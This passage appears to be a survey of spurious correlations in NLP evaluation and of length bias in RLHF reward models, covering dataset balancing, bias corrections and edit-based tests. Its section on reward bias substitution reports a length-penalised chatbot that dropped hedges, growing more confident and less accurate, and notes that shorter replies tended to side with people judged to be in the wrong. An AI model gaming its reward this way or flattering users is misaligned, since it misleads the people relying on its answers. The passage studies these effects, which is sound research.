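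Schwartz and Stanovsky reply that this kind of balancing has no good stopping point. If single words are suspect because context can change their meaning, pairs of words are suspect for the same reason. But balancing pairs can make the task impossible to learn. For example, suppose a label is 1 when exactly one of two switches is on. Neither switch predicts the label alone, so the data already meets Gardner and colleagues' condition. Balancing the pairs as well would give every setting of the two switches both labels equally often, so the switches would no longer predict the label even together.

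They also object that many of these correlations are useful knowledge. For example, a model asked in 2022 who the president of the United States was, with no further context, should have answered Joe Biden, even though the answer would be different for 2019 or for a television series. A model trained on a dataset that balances out such defaults learns not to assume a default answer.

Schwartz and Stanovsky also point to what happened after dataset builders filtered out examples that were easy for existing models. Within a year or two, larger models had solved the filtered sets. On HellaSWAG, a test of common sense, accuracy rose from 47% to 93%. Schwartz and Stanovsky believe the larger models found subtler correlations. The scores are consistent with that explanation, but also with the models having become better at the task.

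Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, separates two questions that the strict view combines: whether a feature predicts the label, and whether changing the feature would change the label. In "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" may predict a positive review. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" doesn't change the opinion, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. A feature can also affect the label without predicting it on its own. If half of all positive reviews and half of all negative reviews contain "not", the word is uninformative by itself, but adding it to a sentence reverses the meaning. Correlations alone can't distinguish these cases, so someone who knows the subject has to decide which features should affect the label.

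Much of the dispute is about training data, and that part doesn't apply to tests. Gardner and colleagues accept that a system for sorting reviews benefits from noticing "amazing", but they want the word controlled when the goal is to measure understanding. Balancing the word in a test doesn't change what any model has learned. An evaluator can therefore match freely on a feature like "pizza", which can be changed on its own without changing the right answer.

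Features that partly determine the right answer need more care. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that such features are the more common kind in language tasks, and that a model should neither ignore them nor rely on them alone. Topic is such a feature in a search test, because a passage on the wrong topic rarely answers the query and a good ranker has to take that into account. Matching on topic is still legitimate, since passages on the same topic can differ in whether they contain the answer. But the result only measures how well the ranker chooses among on-topic passages, and it is not a fault for the ranker to use topic elsewhere. Matching goes too far when people can no longer tell which item is better.

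### Length as part of quality

Length is harder to classify than topic or "pizza". *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proposes a correction for length but leaves open whether zero correlation between length and preference is the right goal, because people often value detail and sometimes ask for it. Fein and colleagues set a narrower goal for their mathematics test, which is that extra words should not change the reward when correctness stays the same, so that wordiness alone can't make a wrong answer win.

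In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) study how to separate real quality from bias by comparing annotators. When nobody has named the biased feature in advance, their method keeps what all the annotators respond to and discards what only some of them respond to. They point out that a bias shared by every annotator would look exactly like real quality. If everyone prefers longer answers, for example, collecting more preference votes won't show whether longer answers are better.

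In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) balanced the training data of reward models so that the longer response won as often as the shorter one for every size of length difference. The correlation in this table is between a response's length and its reward.

| Dataset | Accuracy, standard → balanced | Correlation, standard → balanced |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, long answers rated by people | 61.5% → 52.6% | 0.72 → −0.13 |
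| Stack, technical answers ranked by votes | 70% → 61.9% | 0.55 → −0.09 |
| RLCD, generated helpful and unhelpful replies | 80% → 73.1% | 0.67 → 0.62 |

On WebGPT, balancing removed the preference for length and left a model barely better than guessing. Perhaps the standard model had learned little except length. Balancing may also have removed useful detail along with the length, or the labels may be too noisy for any model to do much better. A human score on the same pairs would help narrow down these explanations. Another intervention in the same study lowered the WebGPT correlation to 0.35 with an accuracy of 62.5%, so the model could reach the original accuracy with a weaker preference for length.

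On RLCD, the correlation between reward and length hardly changed after balancing. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.53 in a reward model trained on data whose preferred responses were shorter on average. Such a correlation can reflect bias, or the longer responses may have been better. In either case, balanced training data doesn't guarantee a reward model whose scores are uncorrelated with length.

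Corrections for biases such as length can also make answers worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) reviews 30 published studies of such corrections and lists five in which the true quality of the answers fell in at least one setting. The five include the work of Singhal and colleagues and *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025), which aimed to reduce length bias.

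Length balancing is most likely to do harm where people have good reason to want a longer answer, and an overall score can hide this. These invented error rates show how:

| Prompts for which people prefer | Before balancing | After balancing |
|---|---|---|
| the longer answer | 10% | 25% |
| the shorter answer | 50% | 25% |

If the two kinds of prompt are equally common, the overall error rate falls from 30% to 25%. If people prefer the longer answer for 80% of prompts, the error rate rises from 18% to 25%. An evaluator therefore needs both rows and an estimate of how common each kind of prompt is in actual use. A length-balanced test would show only the improvement, because it gives the two rows equal weight.

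Developers can avoid some of this trade-off by varying length and content separately. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee) does this with generated pairs of responses, so that a reward model can learn the effect of content separately from the effect of length.

### After a model has trained on the negatives

Accuracy on matched negatives can show what a model has learned only if its developers haven't trained it on similar negatives or used the test to choose between versions. A model trained on such negatives may have learned whatever separates them from the positives in that dataset, including flaws in the matching. For example, Aggazzotti and colleagues trained a classifier on their strictest phone-call pairs. It did very well on such pairs but hardly better than guessing on ordinary ones. Gardner and colleagues suggest building training and test data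 by different processes, so that what a model learns from flaws in the training data is less likely to help it on the test.

A model's shortcuts also change during training. Liu, Miao and colleagues measured how strongly each training pair's ranking depended on surface features. When they weighted the pairs using measurements taken once, before training, the model's overall accuracy on RM-Bench was 66.4%, lower than the 69.0% from standard training. Repeating the measurements throughout training raised it to 73.1%.

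Removing one shortcut may simply make another more attractive. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They trained a small chatbot, Llama-3.2-3B, to maximise the score from a reward model minus a penalty for length:

$$\tilde{R}(x,y) = R(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{number of tokens}}{100}$$

They used three values of λ, with four training runs for each. These are the averages for the lowest and highest values:

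| Measure | No penalty (λ = 0) | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| confidence stated by the chatbot | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUC of stated confidence for right against wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| accuracy on open trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The length penalty shortened the chatbot's answers as intended, but it also made the chatbot more confident and less accurate on trivia. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused the change. Hedging adds words, and reward models tend to give hedged answers lower scores, so under a length penalty, leaving out hedges raises the reward for both reasons.

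The experiment covered one small chatbot and one reward model, and it penalised length directly instead of training on matched negatives. Shorter responses may also have left the chatbot less room to work out the answer, which could lower accuracy without a shift towards confidence. Still, the result would have counted as a success in a test that checked only for length bias.

Such side effects are likely when features occur together. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 replies by eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for model and prompt. Rewarding short replies could therefore also reward flattery.

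They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can settle whether a correction worked. In their mathematical example, a reward model and its correction get identical benchmark results in four cases, even if the benchmark uses the true quality of every response. The cases differ only in which chatbot the developer starts from, yet training with the corrected scores leads to a different result in each: real improvement, improvement with a new bias, a new bias without improvement, or deterioration. This is possible because different chatbots produce different responses, and the benchmark contains only some of them. The researchers therefore recommend using the corrected reward model with at least two different chatbots and measuring the correctness, length, confidence and flattery of the resulting answers. None of the 30 published studies they reviewed reported enough to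 rule out a substitution.

### Comparisons between prompts

Pairwise accuracy also doesn't measure how scores compare across prompts, and Bradley–Terry scores for different prompts have no common zero. This matters when a developer keeps the best 30% of answers to thousands of prompts, but not when the developer picks the best of several answers to one prompt.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, compared reward models trained on responses that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4, with four responses per prompt. One version learned only the differences within prompts, and another also learned each prompt's average rating. The researchers then kept the highest-scoring 30% of responses across 1,123 new prompts.

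| Size of reward model | Pairwise accuracy, with averages / differences only | Advantage in helpfulness of the responses kept, with averages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 73.4% / 74.2% | 0.095 points |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 75.3% / 76.1% | 0.118 points |

The version that was better at ranking answers to the same prompt selected worse responses overall. The differences were small, but the advantage in helpfulness appeared in all five training runs at each size.

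In another experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took six finished reward models and subtracted an estimate of each prompt's average score. Every within-prompt ranking stayed the same, so pairwise accuracy could not change. But the subtraction changed 23% to 50% of the selected responses and lowered their mean helpfulness by 0.07 to 0.33 points. Responses selected using the original scores had a mean helpfulness of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection.

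The size of this effect depends on how much quality varies between prompts. The experiments also measured the selected responses, and a preliminary comparison found no difference between chatbots trained on the two kinds of selection. Thresholds still raise a similar problem. For five of the six models, a cutoff that kept 30% of the responses to one group of prompts kept 46% to 60% on a related dataset. Matched negatives can't reveal this because the two items in each pair share an anchor. A search engine that has to decide whether any result is good enough to show needs a separate test.

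### Claims and the evidence they need

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The model uses something besides the matched features. | Its accuracy is clearly above that of a classifier trained on those features. |
| A given feature has little effect on its rankings. | Changing only that feature, in either item and in both directions, rarely reverses a ranking. |
| The model responds to the intended signal. | Edits that change only the signal change the ranking as they should, and edits of similar size that leave the signal alone do not. |
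| The model judges these pairs as well as people do. | People and the model have similar scores on the same pairs with the same information. |
| The ability extends beyond this test. | The result holds for new sources and for negatives made in another way, none of them used to train or choose the model. |
| The model is good enough for a particular use. | A direct measurement of that use gives good results. |

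*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes the two kinds of edit in the table. An invariance test changes something that should not affect the label, and a sensitivity test makes the smallest change that should reverse it. A ranker needs both tests, because one that gives every item nearly the same score would pass many invariance tests, and one that reacts to any edit would pass many sensitivity tests.

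Suppose a correct solution finds that a train covering 120 km in two hours averages 60 km/h. Writing "kilometres per hour" in full should hardly affect its score, while changing the result to 40 should lower it. But a model could spot the wrong result without reading the question, because 120 divided by two isn't 40. A better edit also changes the time to three hours throughout the solution, so that the arithmetic is consistent and only a comparison with the question reveals the mistake. This matters because Xu and colleagues found that reward models could judge solutions almost as well without the question as with it.

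If every edit makes an item worse, the model can learn to penalise edited text. Gardner and colleagues calculate that edits should change the correct label about half the time, whichever words they alter. They compared two datasets that people had edited by hand, one of yes-or-no questions and one of film reviews. In the questions, edits involving a typical word changed the answer 43% of the time, and almost no word in the edited versions predicted the answer. In the reviews, every edit reversed the label, and the edited versions had about as many predictive words as the originals. The calculation assumes that edits to different words are independent, which is not true of human editing, so Gardner and colleagues treat the 50% figure as a guideline.

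Some signals, such as who wrote a text, can't be changed without changing something else too. An authorship test can show that a model uses more than topic, and that its success carries over to new topics, platforms and periods. It can't show directly that the model responds to authorship itself, so that claim depends on how many other explanations the evaluator has ruled out.
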